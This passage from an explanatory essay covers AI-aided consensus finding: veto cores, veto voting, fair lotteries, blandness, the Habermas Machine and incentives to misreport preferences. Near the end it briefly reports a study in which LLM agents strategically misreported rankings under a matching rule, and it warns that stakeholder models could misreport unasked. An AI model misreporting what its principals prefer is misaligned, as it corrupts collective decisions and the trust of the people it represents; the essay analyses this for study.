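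In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one response had everyone's approval. This is encouraging for the stricter requirement of unanimous acceptance, because not flagging a response is close to saying one could live with it. Each case offered only four responses, so a system that can write new ones might find an acceptable response more often.

Protecting minorities can also make the outcome worse for the population as a whole. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) studies a general version of the core that allows different weights for each voter and each option. Researchers in this field model voters and options as points in space, with each voter preferring closer options. They compare the winner's total distance from the voters with that of the best option, the one with the smallest total. If each option's weight is its share of first-place votes, the winner's total is at most three times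 the best possible, and no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee better. If all *m* options have equal weight, as in Moulin's core, the total can be 2*m* − 1 times the best possible, or seven times for four options. These are worst cases, and intermediate weights give up some minority protection for a better guarantee on the total.

### Extending the core to unlimited statements

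A language model can write an endless number of texts, so "70 per cent of the options" needs a new meaning. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the share of options with a probability. It fixes a reference distribution, such as a language model's outputs for a given prompt, and measures the size of a set of statements by the chance that a random draw from that distribution falls in the set.

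If there are infinitely many statements, the exact core can be empty. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as likely as the one before, and everyone prefers higher numbers. The whole population can then block any statement, because everyone prefers the next one. Chooi and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance ε, so that a coalition can block a statement only if its share of the population plus the total probability of the statements it prefers is more than 1 + ε. They score a statement by the smallest tolerance that would put it in the core, so zero is the best score. A score of .05 means roughly that one would have to ignore 5 per cent of the population in each coalition to stop anyone from blocking the statement.

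A coalition whose members all rank a statement last can block it only if their share of the population is larger than the statement's probability under the reference distribution. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and an insult to a minority 1 per cent of the time. Even a small minority can block the insult because it is so rare. If the model wrote such insults 40 per cent of the time, the minority would have to make up more than 40 per cent of the population to block them.

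In the high-street example, the choice of distribution alone can change the answer:

| Source of the weights | P | N | T | V | Answer left in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | N: leave it open |
| Reference model | .30 | .20 | .05 | .45 | V: "all interests should be weighed" |
| Model of a random resident | .17 | .45 | .20 | .18 | N: leave it open |

With the reference model's weights, group A can block N, because 22 per cent is more than .20. But group B can now block the trial, because it prefers both N and the vague answer to it, and together they have a weight of .65. So whoever writes the reference model's prompt holds much of the power that the core is meant to share out. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without preference training, which may be more politically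 moderate, or drawing a random voter and having a model answer from that person's point of view. Drawing voters at random makes popular statements harder to block, which is why N is not blocked in the last row.

### Vote by veto

To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Draw a number of statements from the reference distribution.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
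3. Delete that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

The paper proves that the surviving statement is very likely to be within the tolerance if the number of statements is large enough. That number depends on the tolerance and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the size of the population. For a tolerance of .05 and a 5 per cent risk, the formula gives about 48,000 statements and almost as many questions to voters. Producing a good statement is much easier than identifying one, since 60 random statements are enough to include one in the core at the same tolerance and risk. The number needed to identify it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this.

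People find it easier to compare two statements than to pick the worst from a long list. A voter can find the worst statement by comparing two at a time and keeping the less preferred one for the next comparison. Removing the worst statement and repeating the process until one remains takes 190 comparisons for 20 statements, but more than a billion for 48,000. Real residents could manage only the smaller task. Stakeholder models could make far more comparisons, but they might predict their groups' preferences incorrectly.

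### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues' experiments suggest that small samples often work well. For each of six political topics, they took 100 personas, which are invented people with detailed descriptions, and had the language model GPT-5 mini write a statement for each one. The same model then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The voting rules saw only 20 personas and 20 statements, and the researchers measured the winner's shortfall against the full set. The results for abortion were:

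| Rule | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | .0008 |
| Borda | .0075 |
| Schulze | .0108 |
| Instant runoff | .0203 |
| Random choice | .0609 |
| Plurality | .0865 |

In veto by consumption, all voters wear down their least favourite statements at the same speed, so nobody goes first. Borda favours statements with a high average ranking, and plurality counts only first choices. The Habermas Machine uses Schulze, which always picks the statement that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one.

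Plurality did worse than random choice on all six topics, presumably because a statement can be the favourite of a few people and strongly disliked by many others. This is a strong reason not to choose common ground by counting favourites. The success of veto by consumption is less surprising, since its inventors designed it to pick from the core. Borda came close to it on some topics, with .0005 on healthcare against .0003 for veto by consumption. One model played all the voters, so the results show how the rules behave on plausible rankings, not how much common ground real people would find.

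The researchers also prompted a language model to write a common-ground statement directly. On abortion, its statements had an average shortfall of .0103 when the prompt contained only the topic, .0055 when it included the 20 statements, and .0030 when it also included either the rankings or descriptions of the voters. These shortfalls are smaller than Schulze's but larger than those of veto by consumption.

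The model did much worse when all the voters were conservative personas. Its shortfall on abortion was .2775 when it was given only the topic and .1065 when it was given the voters' descriptions, compared with .1751 for a random choice and .0013 for veto by consumption. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers tune models towards the general population. A town whose views differ from the national average should therefore be wary of letting a model choose a fair compromise. It can still let a model write the candidates, if the model is given the residents' views and the residents or their stakeholder models cast the vetoes.

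### A fair lottery

A system can also share power by dividing probability among statements. Blair and Larson propose a lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. They measure a person's satisfaction with a statement by the probability that the person's model assigns to it.

The lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no coalition could take its share of the probability and use it to make at least one member better off and none worse off. A coalition of a third of the people, for example, would control a third of the lottery and get nothing from the rest. Nash welfare guarantees this property for every coalition, whether or not anyone has identified it as a group.

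With three equal groups, the town's Nash lottery picks N with probability .65 and P with probability .35, which gives group A an expected satisfaction of .25. If A left with its third of the probability and put it all on P, it would get .70/3, or .23, so it has no reason to leave. Always recommending the trial fails the test because it gives A only .19 and B only .14, and each could get .23 alone.

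To build the lottery, Blair and Larson list the possible statements, calculate each person's satisfaction with each one, and solve for the best probabilities. The system can then write one token at a time, choosing each in proportion to the total probability of the statements it could lead to. They tested this on an artificial set of 81 four-token sequences. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, but coalitions could improve on a uniform lottery and on the single statement with the highest total satisfaction, and these improvements grew as opinions became more polarised.

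There are far too many real statements to list. Choosing several tokens at a time reduces the number, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain on the list. Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the list omits the statements everybody likes.

*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) shows that, for lotteries over harms, one natural way of adapting the core can leave an individual without a fair share. A stricter version, in which a coalition that leaves must assume everyone else will respond in the worst possible way, guarantees each individual that share.

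### Different answers for different groups

Protecting groups is easier when they don't have to share an answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for AI services that know something about their users. The developers name the groups in advance, and one person can belong to several. The method keeps a separate lottery over responses for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the lotteries of that user's groups, asks the user to compare two responses, and updates those lotteries.

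With enough users, no single lottery could win comparisons against the method by more than a small margin, on average, in any named group. Under a standard model of how people choose, this also limits how far each group's average satisfaction can fall below what that group's best single lottery would give. The limit depends on how consistently people's choices follow their preferences. If choices are fairly noisy (a consistency of 1 in the model), the best lottery would give a group at most 1.08 times the average satisfaction it gets from the method. At a consistency of 4, it would give at most 2.07 times as much. The guarantee is looser when choices are more consistent because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

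Small groups get weaker protection, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users in the group. The margin is about five times as large for a group with 1 per cent of users as for one with 25 per cent.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping them by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise. For the group that fared worst, the best single lottery was 1.08 times as good as what the method gave it. The ratio was 1.28 for a standard method that gives everyone the same lottery and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random, so the standard method left the worst-off group with less than random choice would.

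The method loses its main advantage when everyone has to share one answer, as with the high street. Its guarantee also covers only a group's average satisfaction, so some members could receive answers they could not accept and would have no veto.

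## Whether outputs acceptable to all are bland

A system that gives every group a veto may produce only statements too empty for anyone to have a reason to object. This can happen in the high-street example, where a system with a threshold of .05 can produce answer V, "all interests should be weighed", nine times out of ten.

### What makes an answer bland

An answer is bland if it gives little information about what to do, makes few commitments, or wins agreement through wording that each side interprets differently. A town can test for all three.

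One way to measure the information in an answer is to count the plans it rules out. Suppose the council has eight plans for the street and considers them equally likely. An answer that leaves *n* of them open carries log₂(8/*n*) bits of information. V leaves all eight open, so it carries none. If two of the plans are weekend trials with a review, differing only in length, T leaves both open and carries log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Unusual wording does not add information of this kind. A poetic version of V would be very improbable under every model but would still rule out no plans.

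The town can measure commitments with a scale that Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, adapted from research on how precisely legislators write laws. A text scores 0 if it takes no clear stance, 1 if it gives a general direction, 2 if it specifies a detail such as an amount, and 3 if it specifies several details that depend on one another. V scores 0. T probably scores 3, because the choice of days, the trial period and the review depend on one another.

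Double meanings are harder to count, but the town can ask members of each group separately what the council would do next if it followed the text. After reading V, group A might expect a closure and group B might expect none. If both groups still accept V, they agree only on its wording. After reading T, both would expect barriers across the street on Saturday.

A compromise can also leave everyone unenthusiastic, but it requires each side to give something up. Under T, group A gives up closure on weekdays and group B gives up driving there at weekends, while V requires nobody to give up anything.

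Leaving things out can also be useful. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people can support protecting an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, hope for new medicines, or have religious reasons. T could be such an agreement, since A and B can accept it for different reasons. Sunstein also discussed agreements on an abstract principle that leave its application open, as when the drafters of a constitution agree on equality. V looks more like these. They can be valuable when an institution such as a court has the job of working out the details, but V doesn't assign that job to anyone.

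### Why safe wording wins acceptance

Specific claims give people more to object to. Suppose each of three groups has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any one commitment, independently of the others. All three would accept a text with one commitment 73 per cent of the time, a text with five 21 per cent of the time, and a text with none every time.

The calculation exaggerates the problem, because adding a detail can also remove an objection, as the review in T may do for B. But someone who doesn't know why people object can't tell which detail would help, so being vague is an easier way to gain support.

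Ravi and colleagues interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants, then had GPT-4.1 predict how strongly each interviewee would support any new policy. They asked 44 American university students to write policies with as much predicted support as possible, and offered a $50 bonus for the most successful. Some students could hear recordings of the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

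Both groups of students raised predicted support from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent. But on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the policies of students who could hear the reasons averaged .46, and those of students who couldn't averaged .35. The difference was on the border of statistical significance. One student without access to the reasons described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

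Most of the difference in quality came from whether a policy acknowledged opposing views. Specificity averaged 1.68 out of 3 with the reasons and 1.57 without them, a gap that could easily be chance. Even students who knew only the numbers usually gave more than a general direction. A language model predicted the support, so the study shows how people write to score well with a stakeholder model, which is the situation in the town's system. It doesn't show whether real interviewees would have accepted the results.

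Writing one token at a time makes blandness more likely. A token-level product favours openings that suit every model, as when GPT-2 ranked "a great guy" above "Carl Sagan". Searching further ahead helps only if the score rewards content. Blair and Larson print three statements about how to improve Warren County, Kentucky, from their test with residents. The statement with the lowest worst-case perplexity, 3.29, calls for action on "pressing issues" such as housing, transport and mental health, and for an inclusive community. The one with the highest, 14.08, includes traffic cameras, arts education and renters' rights. This is a single run, and none of the statements contains a date or a budget, but one would expect this ranking from a score that rewards predictable words.

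A plain product also favours bland answers because it counts the reference model once for every group. Suppose the reference model now gives V a probability of .40 and T a probability of .05, so V is 8 times as likely as T. Three groups like the trial, and each group's model triples the odds of T against V, which leaves V 8/3 times as likely as T. Multiplying the three models makes V (8/3)³, or about 19, times as likely as T, although every group's model raised the odds of T. Dividing out the two extra copies of the reference model makes T 3³/8, or about 3.4, times as likely as V.

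| Rule | Three groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | V by 19 to 1 | V by 18,000 to 1 |
| Geometric mean | V by 2.7 to 1 | V by 2.7 to 1 |
| Corrected product | T by 3.4 to 1 | T by 7,400 to 1 |

With the plain product, each new group that likes the trial makes the trial less likely. The geometric mean avoids the overcounting, but V is still more likely than T because the reference model prefers V by 8 to 1 and the geometric mean only triples the odds of T. If the designer gives the models exponents and keeps one copy of the reference model, T becomes more likely than V once the exponents add up to more than about 1.9. They add up to 1 in the geometric mean and to 3 in the corrected product. A designer who wants a cautious system that stays close to the reference model therefore has to accept some of that model's blandness.

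### Ordinary preference training has a similar tendency

Developers can get bland answers even without requiring unanimity. Halpern and colleagues explain that ordinary preference training, in an idealised form, ranks responses by their Borda scores.

Training adjusts each response's score until the average win rate predicted from the scores equals the response's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

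The Borda score rewards being fairly acceptable to many people. Suppose three equal groups each have a favourite plan, rank a fourth option, V, second, and are indifferent between the other two groups' plans. V beats two of its three rivals in every group, so its Borda score is 2/3. Each group's plan beats all three rivals in its own group. In each of the other groups it only ties with one rival, which counts as half a win, so its score is 4/9. V wins although it is nobody's favourite. Some developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which leads to Copeland's rule, a count of majority victories. V wins under that rule too, because two of the three groups prefer it to any given plan.

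Halpern and colleagues note that critics have long accused the Borda count of favouring bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Training can make this worse because the higher a response's Borda score, the more training raises its probability relative to the reference model. A high-scoring answer that was already common therefore becomes even more common.

The Borda count doesn't give anyone a veto, though. If the town's groups rank the four original answers by their models' probabilities, leaving the street open has the highest Borda score, .67, even though group A ranks it last. The trial and the vague answer tie at .50, and closing the street gets .33. Ordinary training would therefore favor leaving the street open despite A's ranking, and it would not favor the trial over the vague answer. Blandness is a real drawback of requiring everyone's acceptance,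 but it is a weak argument for going back to ordinary preference training.

### What people thought of consensus statements

A statement can score well on a measure of common ground without containing anything specific to the people it is for. In Chooi and colleagues' simulations, a model given only the topic sometimes wrote better common-ground statements than one also given 20 opinions. Its average shortfall was smaller on five of the six topics (.0045 against .0128 on policing, for example), but on trust in institutions it did worse than a random choice.

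*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether real people's opinions made a difference. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model, trained on highly rated consensus statements, drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

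More than 70 per cent of the time, the groups preferred these statements to ones the same underlying model produced with only a prompt. Participants also rated the system's best statement above the best opinion by another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because members wrote their opinions to express a view, not to find agreement.

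About half the questions divided a group. On 40.8 per cent of those, at least one of the system's statements got some agreement from every member. This is encouraging for unanimous acceptance, at least in small groups.

The best evidence against blandness comes from cases in which the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by .47 of a point on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality almost as highly. If the statements had been platitudes, leaving out an opinion should have made no difference to agreement.

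The one example in the main text, which the researchers picked at random from divisive questions, isn't bland either. One participant wanted lower speed limits, partly to reduce pollution. Another wanted some of the lower limits reduced further, and the third was mostly content. The system's statement was that current limits are appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and people should be educated about pollution. This takes a position, but it rejects the first participant's request for lower limits. That is a risk of choosing the statement with the highest average score. A system that required everyone's acceptance might have had to give a vaguer answer.

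Bakker and colleagues tried choosing statements by the lowest agreement predicted for any member, and by the product of everyone's predicted agreement. Neither rule reliably changed the average rating or the least satisfied member's rating. They suggest that choosing by the average may already take minority views into account. They didn't compare how specific the statements were under the different rules, which would have been the most useful test of whether the minimum rule makes answers blander.

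### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers went on to build the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. It works as follows:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner from these predictions. The machine repeats this to produce several statements.
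3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. The participants write criticisms of the winning statement. The machine uses them to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.
5. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those written by a group member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

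A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators'. This is direct evidence that a search for agreement need not produce less informative text. But the mediators were not professionals, and the panel rated how informative the statements were, not how many commitments they made. Tessler and colleagues also point out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of expressing a single view. "Some of us want the street closed and others fear for the shops" is clear, informative and easy for everyone to endorse, but it doesn't recommend any action.

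To study how the machine treated minorities, the researchers placed every opinion and group statement on a line from agreement to disagreement with a proposal, and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of .29 in the first statements and .36 in the revised ones, probably because the first statements leaned towards the majority and the minority criticised them. The panel of outside raters found no clear difference between the machine's statements and the mediators' in whether they included the minority's view, but that comparison had no criticism stage.

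A statement can be in the middle of the line without being a compromise. T and V would both lie between closing the street and leaving it open, T because it gives each side something and V because it gives neither side anything. Better evidence comes from the revised statements, which participants chose over the originals 64 to 68 per cent of the time. A further experiment found that versions using the criticisms did better than versions that ignored them. Criticism evidently added something people wanted, which is hard to explain if the machine was only making its statements vaguer.

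None of this tests a unanimity requirement. Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. If a slight majority prefers an insult to 99 interchangeable neutral statements, the insult wins, because the number of near-copies doesn't affect the result. A majority rule can pick a distinctive statement because it can override some people's objections. The two studies also come from overlapping teams and draw on British participants, so independent tests with a strict acceptance rule would be useful.

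*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 objection by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Volpe also objects that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. On this view, a statement that everyone endorses could still be a failure if it cuts short an argument that people needed to have. The criticism is weaker for the high street, where the council has to do something, than for a question such as whether the country is a good democracy.

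The machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that optimising for endorsement among many people might produce short, bland statements, even though statements for small groups were informative. A strict requirement of acceptance would make this worse because, as with the Sejm's veto, somebody is more likely to object when more people can.

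The developers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole town. Residents could check the statements at every stage, see where a specific proposal had disappeared, and ask why. But nothing in the procedure prevents proposals from disappearing, and each merger is another chance to drop whatever some table disliked. The developers present this as a subject for research, not a tested solution.

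### Making agreed answers more specific

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum level of informativeness. The town could reject any answer that scores below 2 on the specificity scale, which would remove V and keep T. Automating this check seems feasible, since Claude Opus 4.6's specificity scores on 12 statements agreed closely with those of two human coders (.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

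The minimum should apply to specificity, not overall quality. In Ravi and colleagues' quality score, specificity, justification and acknowledging other views each count for a third. A statement that acknowledged everyone's views but proposed nothing would score .33, close to the average for students who couldn't hear the interviewees' reasons. The details must also concern the question. "The council should weigh all interests at three public meetings in March" gives details about the meetings but none about cars.

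Setting a minimum makes the system abstain more often. Under the strictest form of consensus sampling, the system has a .26 chance of answering in each round, and V accounts for .10 of that. If V no longer counts as an answer, the chance of abstaining after five rounds rises from .22 to .42. The minimum is probably still worthwhile for a town that has another way to decide, since V would not have settled the decision anyway.

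The wording of the question may also help. In Ravi and colleagues' experiment, students wrote much more specific policies about the minimum wage than about hiring. With access to the reasons, they averaged 68 per cent of the maximum specificity on wages and 44 per cent on hiring. The wage question calls for a number, which is hard to give vaguely. The students also knew more about wages and always did that task first, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, the town could ask "on which days, if any, should the street be closed?" without any drawback.

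Another approach is to give more weight to agreement on the issues that matter. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) place opinions along a single line and look for the stretch with the most expected agreement, taking into account how prominent each issue is. Under such a measure, agreeing that the street should be clean would count for little in a dispute about cars. But a single line can't represent every conflict, and groups may disagree about which issues matter.

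Judging whole texts avoids favouring those with safe openings. In Blair and Larson's tests, taking the best of several complete samples lowered the worst-case perplexity from 18.6 with one sample to 9.0 with ten and 6.9 with twenty, but fifty samples did no better than twenty. These figures suggest that a town wouldn't need a huge number of drafts, but perplexity favours predictable text, so the town should score whole drafts for acceptance and specificity instead. Sampling still fails if the reference model hardly ever writes a compromise. If it includes the trial in one of every 1,000 drafts, a set of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing it.

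Conditional proposals can win acceptance by being more specific. Suppose A wants the street closed and expects the shops to do well, while B opposes closure only because it expects them to lose trade. The system could propose closing the street for six months and reopening it if takings fall by more than 5 per cent. Both groups can accept this because each expects its prediction to be right. One of Ravi and colleagues' students similarly proposed that companies recruit abroad only when foreign applicants are demonstrably more skilled and otherwise train domestic workers.

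Such proposals work best when a conflict rests on different predictions. If B's members just want to drive down the street, no figure for takings will satisfy them. The groups also have to agree on who collects the figures and what else could explain a fall in takings, or they will end up arguing about the figures instead of the cars.

When the conflict is about what people want, a bargain across several issues may work better. Suppose group A values the weekend trial at 6 and group B values it at −2, while B values free evening parking behind the shops at 5 and A values it at −1. If neither group will accept a loss, B will block the trial on its own and A will block the parking on its own. Both can accept the two measures together, which leave A with a gain of 5 and B with a gain of 3. Vague wording would make this agreement harder, because B has no reason to accept the trial unless the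 text clearly promises the parking.

The system would have to search for such packages, since ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 combinations. Stakeholder models could score them all quickly, but Kumagae and Kaneko's results suggest that models often mispredict which views the same person holds together, and support for a package depends on that. So the town should ask real members of each group about the most promising packages. It should also include all the groups that would pay for them, because A and B could easily agree on free parking at group C's expense.

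## How groups can gain by misreporting what they accept

Stakeholder models are trained on what group members say they would accept, so the system depends on honest answers. Members who know that a firm refusal blocks an output have a reason to refuse things they would actually tolerate. A campaign could exploit this without tampering with a model, by persuading enough of group B's members to mark every weekend closure as unacceptable.

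### An exaggeration game

Suppose the town uses the product of experts, and groups A and B can each tell one lie. B can cut its probability for T (the weekend trial) from .14 to .0001 and move the difference to N (leaving the street open). A can cut its probability for N from .01 to .0001 and move the difference to P (closing the street). C is always honest. A group's payoff is the probability that its honest model gives to the output, averaged over the outputs the system might produce.

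| Reports | Chance of N | Chance of T | Chance of V | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | .16 | .52 | .29 | .143 | .233 |
| Only B exaggerates | .39 | .001 | .58 | .087 | .358 |
| Only A exaggerates | .002 | .62 | .35 | .169 | .142 |
| Both exaggerate | .006 | .001 | .93 | .135 | .145 |

Each group gains by exaggerating, whatever the other does. B's lie raises its payoff from .233 to .358 if A is honest, and from .142 to .145 if A lies too. A gains .026 if B is honest and .048 if B lies. Yet when both exaggerate, both do worse than if both had been honest, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The system then gives the vague answer V 93 per cent of the time, because it is the only answer that no group has reported as close to intolerable. If a town keeps getting bland answers, the cause may be misreporting as well as the rule.

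The game is only an illustration. It treats a model's probabilities as its group's satisfaction, allows each group a single lie, and leaves out later questions, on which groups could punish each other for lying. But someone has to notice a lie before groups can punish it, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that a platform can't easily detect misreports when people's true preferences are hidden and may change over time.

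One fix is to set a floor of .01 on the probabilities groups can report. This stops A's lie, since A's honest probability for N is already .01, but hardly affects B's. B can still raise its payoff from .233 to .342 by reporting .01 for T. A higher floor would reduce the gain further, but it would also weaken honest objections.

Large groups may find it hard to coordinate a lie, because one resident's answers barely change a model trained on thousands. AI agents acting for the groups might misreport without that coordination. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models rank possible partners under rules that then paired everyone up. One rule, the Boston mechanism, favours participants who rank a partner first, so it rewards them for not wasting their first choice. Agents that misreported their rankings under this rule often got a more desirable partner, but misreporting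 often backfired under a more complicated rule. A town that tells its stakeholder models to advance their groups' interests, and not just to report their groups' judgements, could get misreporting that no resident asked for.

### The minimum rule and the threshold

B gains less from lying under the minimum rule, where its payoff rises from .160 to .184. Moving probability to N doesn't help B under this rule, because the rule uses only the lowest probability any model gives N, which is A's. A's lie raises A's payoff only from .168 to .174. If A lies, B does slightly better by being honest about the trial (.139) than by lying about it (.138), though B can still gain by lowering its probability for P instead (.144).

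*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of someone gaining by misreporting to a training method that maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Two people are choosing between responses X and Y, which are scored on two qualities, say clarity and warmth. X scores 1/2 on each, and Y scores 3/4 on clarity and 0 on warmth. The first person values only clarity, while the second gives each quality a weight of one half. X is worth 1/2 to both of them, and Y is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second, so the method picks X. But if the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes clarity, X appears to be worth nothing to her. The method then picks Y, and she gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

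With a threshold, the most useful lie depends on what happens when the system abstains. Suppose the threshold is .05 and the system picks the passing answer with the highest minimum, which is the trial. B's payoff is then .14. If B reports that the trial is unacceptable, the system gives the vague answer and B gets .15, a gain of only .01. If B rejects everything, the system abstains, cars go on using the street, and B gets .70. One model can always force an abstention, so the group that likes the default best has a strong reason to misreport. A would not gain this way, because an abstention gives A only .01.

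### What no rule can do

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that problems like these are very hard to prevent. Their theorem applies to rules that always pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under every such rule, either one person's favourite always wins or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Gibbard's version covers any procedure in which people submit something and an option wins, so collecting scores or probabilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. A minimum rule, which picks the answer whose lowest score is highest, therefore can't be safe from misreporting in general, however the designer scales the scores.

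The product of experts uses chance, so a later theorem applies to it more closely. In 1977 Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options. He showed that if nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a lottery over two simple kinds of rule, those that depend on a single person's report and those that always choose between the same two options. If an option that everyone ranks first must also win, and there are three or more options, the only such rule is random dictatorship, in which the system draws one person at random and picks that person's favourite. Aanund Hylland extended this last result in 1980 to rules that also use how strongly people feel.

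With equal weights, random dictatorship leaves the town's street open two times in three and closes it otherwise. It never picks the weekend trial, because the trial is nobody's favourite. If the groups may hold any preferences, a rule that always picks an option that is everyone's favourite and never rewards lying can't produce the kind of compromise the proposal aims at.

The product rule does not satisfy Hylland's conditions, since it can give some probability to other options even when everyone has the same favourite. But the exaggeration game shows that it still rewards lying. The theorems also imply that a designer who wants compromises must tolerate some incentive to lie or give up one of the theorems' conditions.

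One way to give up a condition is to allow only two outcomes. If the system puts a single text to the groups and a known default applies unless all of them say yes, no group can gain by lying about which of the two it prefers. This is an advantage of the threshold, but it depends on asking groups which outcome they prefer. Acceptance is a weaker standard than preference, and groups can still gain by misreporting it. For example, B could live with the weekend trial but still prefer an open street. If asked "could you live with this?", B's honest answer is yes, but B would do better by saying no. Groups can also gain by lying once the system can write another draft, because a group may reject a tolerable text in the hope of a better one.

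A designer can also restrict the preferences people may have. Suppose the groups are only deciding how many days a week to close the street, and each likes a plan less the further it is from its ideal. A wants five days, C two and B none. If the council takes the average, A can raise the result from 2.3 days to 3 by claiming to want seven. If it takes the median, the result is two days whether or not A exaggerates, and any lie that moves the median moves it away from the liar's ideal. Hervé Moulin, who also devised the proportional veto core, described the whole family of rules under which no group can gain by lying in this setting in 1980. One of them takes the smallest number anyone names, which lets each group veto every extra day of closure. Here that rule would keep the street open all week, as B wants.

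### Juries and private information

The groups in these examples lie because they want different things. Unanimity can also distort reports when everyone wants the same thing but has different information. In that case, the distortion leads groups to accept too much rather than too little.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) made this argument about juries. Suppose six jurors think a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each then privately receives a piece of evidence that points to the truth with probability .7. All want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence, and a conviction needs every vote.

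A juror whose evidence suggests innocence affects the verdict only if the other five vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If those five vote according to their evidence, they have five signs of guilt against her one sign of innocence, and the odds of guilt are about 30 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, despite her own evidence. But if every juror reasons this way, their votes stop carrying information. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict 65 per cent of the time.

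| Six jurors | Chance of convicting an innocent person | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | .0007 | .88 |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | .19 | .48 |
| Four votes needed, honest votes | .07 | .26 |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts the innocent and acquits the guilty more often than a four-vote rule does. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a unanimous jury convicts an innocent person rises from .14 with three jurors to .21 with twelve.

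In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested these predictions with groups of three and six people, under unanimity and majority rule. Under unanimity, between about a third and a half of those whose information pointed to "innocent" voted "guilty", roughly as the theory predicts. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers could explain both findings by allowing for mistakes. Since a single stray vote can block a unanimous conviction, random errors probably reduce convictions overall.

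*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people in the laboratory behaved quite differently depending on whether they voted at the same time or in turn. The game theorists Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione had shown in 2000 that the same predictions should hold when jurors vote one after another.

The town faces the same problem as a jury whenever its groups share a goal but have seen different evidence. All three groups might want the shops to survive, while each has seen different signs of how a closure would affect the shops. A shopkeeper with doubts may accept the trial because he assumes the others would have refused if it were dangerous. Stakeholder models that judge a text separately don't reason this way on their own, but they can learn to from residents who do. A town can reduce the problem by asking residents what they know before asking what they accept, and by not telling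 them that their answer counts only if everyone else agrees.

### Talking before the vote

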